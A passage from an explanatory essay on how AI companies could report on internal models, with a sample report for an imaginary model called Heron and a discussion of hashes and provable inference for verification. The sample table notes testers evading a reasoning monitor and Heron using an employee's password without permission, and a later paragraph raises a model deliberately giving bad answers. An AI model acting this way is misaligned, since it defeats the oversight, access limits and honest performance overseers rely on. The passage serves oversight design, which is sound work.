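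Disclosures about safety mitigations would include a description of monitoring and the results of attempts to defeat it. Attackers could exploit a detailed description, so the public would get a redacted version and evaluators would receive the rest through secure channels.

**Governance** covers banned uses, who has access, and what happens after an incident. Companies may investigate themselves less thoroughly if they have to publish embarrassing findings. They may also point to a competitor with weaker rules and say their own are good enough. Confidential reviews can help with the first problem but not the second.

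If companies won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four. How do the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public models? What safeguards apply? What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

One proposal would require a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The second condition is important because, at the faster rate estimated for Anthropic, scores on the capabilities index would rise about 6.6 points in 90 days, more than the average gap between the company's internal and public models. Delaney and co-authors have suggested requiring an update whenever something invalidates a company's last safety case, with a longer report for a bigger change. This would save paperwork in quiet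 periods, but the company itself would decide whether its safety case still held.

### A sample report

The table below shows how such a report might look for Heron, the imaginary internal model. The regulator and a third-party evaluator receive every line immediately. The last column shows what happens to each line after that.

| Category | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Finds serious software flaws about twice as often as our best public model | Public |
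| Capabilities | Scores 71% on a test of AI research, against 58% for our best public model | Public |
| Capabilities | Comes from a new pretraining run | Delayed six months, or until release if sooner |
| Capabilities | Accounts for 38% of the computing power we use to run models, up from 22% last quarter | Confidential |
| Usage | Writes code, designs experiments and generates training data | Public |
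| Usage | Typically works for six hours without human steering | Public |
| Usage | Human experts review 40% of changes to the training process | Public |
| Usage | List of the training stages in which Heron takes part | Confidential |
| Safety mitigations | A second model reads Heron's reasoning and alerts staff | Public |
| Safety mitigations | Testers evaded this monitor in 3 of 50 attempts | Delayed until repair, for at most 90 days |
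| Safety mitigations | How the testers evaded it | Confidential |
| Governance | Heron may not change its own weights or start large training runs | Public |
| Governance | About 400 employees have access | Public |
| Governance | Heron once used an employee's password without permission | Delayed 30 days for an investigation |

A line is public if the main harm from publishing it is embarrassment. For example, the company might be embarrassed to admit that experts review only 40% of changes, but a rival can't do much with that figure. A line is delayed if the harm should be temporary, as with a weakness that the company is repairing. The delay has a time limit because otherwise a company could keep a result secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair. A line is confidential if it would help a rival or attacker for a long time.

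Publishing the first line is a close call. It might encourage thieves to target Heron, or rivals to work harder on hacking. But people who defend computer networks need to know that such models exist, and the line doesn't identify any flaws. If Heron were ten times as good as public models, the case for warning software companies privately first would be stronger.

Summary figures don't always solve the problem either. The company could hide how much computing power it uses by publishing an index in which last quarter's share equals 100. Heron's share would then be 173. The index would still reveal the sudden jump, which might alarm a competitor.

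The line about the monitor could make a careful company look worse than one that never tested its monitor. A standard form should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made, so that a company that did no testing has to write zero.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify a report, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" statement is a reason to be less confident about this, since a company can give readers the wrong impression without writing anything false. Specific questions help, because an evaluator with access to the records could check a claim such as experts having reviewed 40% of the changes.

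### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Cryptography can let outsiders check some facts without seeing the information behind them. The simplest method is to publish a hash, as Anthropic did for software flaws that developers hadn't yet fixed. Heron's developer could publish a hash of its full report on the day it sent the report to the regulator. When it later released the delayed lines, the regulator could confirm that they matched the original. If the developer also published a separate hash for each delayed line, the public could check them too.

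Hashes are easy to compute and well understood, but they are also easy to misuse on short entries. Anyone could hash "3 of 50 attempts", then "4 of 50", and so on until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to each entry before hashing it, and revealing the string along with the entry. Even then, a hash can't prove that an entry was true when the company wrote it, and the company can still refuse to reveal the entry.

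A newer method can prove which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, which needn't reveal the secret numbers in the calculation. The basic procedure is:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a code that is tied to one particular set of weights but doesn't reveal them.
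2. Someone asks a question and the model answers.
3. The company produces a proof that the committed weights gave that answer.
4. The person who asked checks the proof without seeing the weights.

An evaluator could use this to confirm Heron's score of 71% without handling the model. It could also help enforce Brinton's rule by proving that a research team's answers came from a public model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development.

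FlashProve is still a prototype, and its proofs multiply the work by 70 to 95, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). On the same hardware, a one-hour test would take roughly three to four days. This might be acceptable for an important test every few months, but it would be impractical for any company to prove everything its models write.

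Spot checks would cost much less. A company could record a hash of every answer, and an inspector could then choose some at random for it to prove. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to 10% to the cost of running the model. Suppose a company secretly used a forbidden model for 1% of its answers. The chance that 300 random checks would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

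This works only for answers the company has recorded. The company could run the forbidden model on other computers and record nothing, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips it had and what they were running. A valid proof also doesn't show that the answers reflect the model's full ability. If Heron deliberately gave bad answers, with or without instructions from the company, the proof would still be valid because the answers did come from Heron.

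The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed could in principle check much more, but they remain speculative. Cryptography also can't verify most of Heron's report. A cryptographic proof can't show that the experts who reviewed 40% of the changes were careful, so an evaluator would still have to read the company's records and talk to its staff.
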